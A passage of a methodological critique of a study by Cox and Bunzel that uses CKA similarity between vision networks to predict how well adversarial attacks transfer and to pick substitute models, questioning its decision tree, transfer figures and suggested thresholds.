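The tree also did well on one family of white-box attacks alone, but its success may have little to do with CKA. With only 20 networks, the number of layers largely identifies each one, and the same networks appeared in the training and test data. Some networks were also easier to fool than others, with average attack success ranging from 68% to 87% depending on the target. For the attacks that the tree predicted well, success hardly depended on which network the attack came from. The tree could therefore have made good predictions by recognising the target from its number of layers, without using similarity. Training it on layer counts alone and testing it on unseen networks would show how much CKA adds.

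Several attacks fooled other networks 92% to 94% of the time, but attacks fooled the networks they were computed on only 87% of the time on average. This is puzzling because, if the researchers counted success the same way in both cases, attacks should usually work better on the networks they were computed on.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* found that attacks transfer more easily between similar vision models, but this general tendency does not justify particular thresholds. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for high similarity and 0.35 for low, and advise companies to adjust them to their own case. Both values lie about two standard deviations from the average of the 20 networks, so many networks would have few or no substitutes in either group.

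Using CKA only to choose substitutes is fairly safe, because the company still runs the attacks and counts the errors. At worst, the choice is no better than random. Using CKA in a regression to estimate the risk from untested substitutes is harder to defend, because a wrong estimate would go unnoticed.
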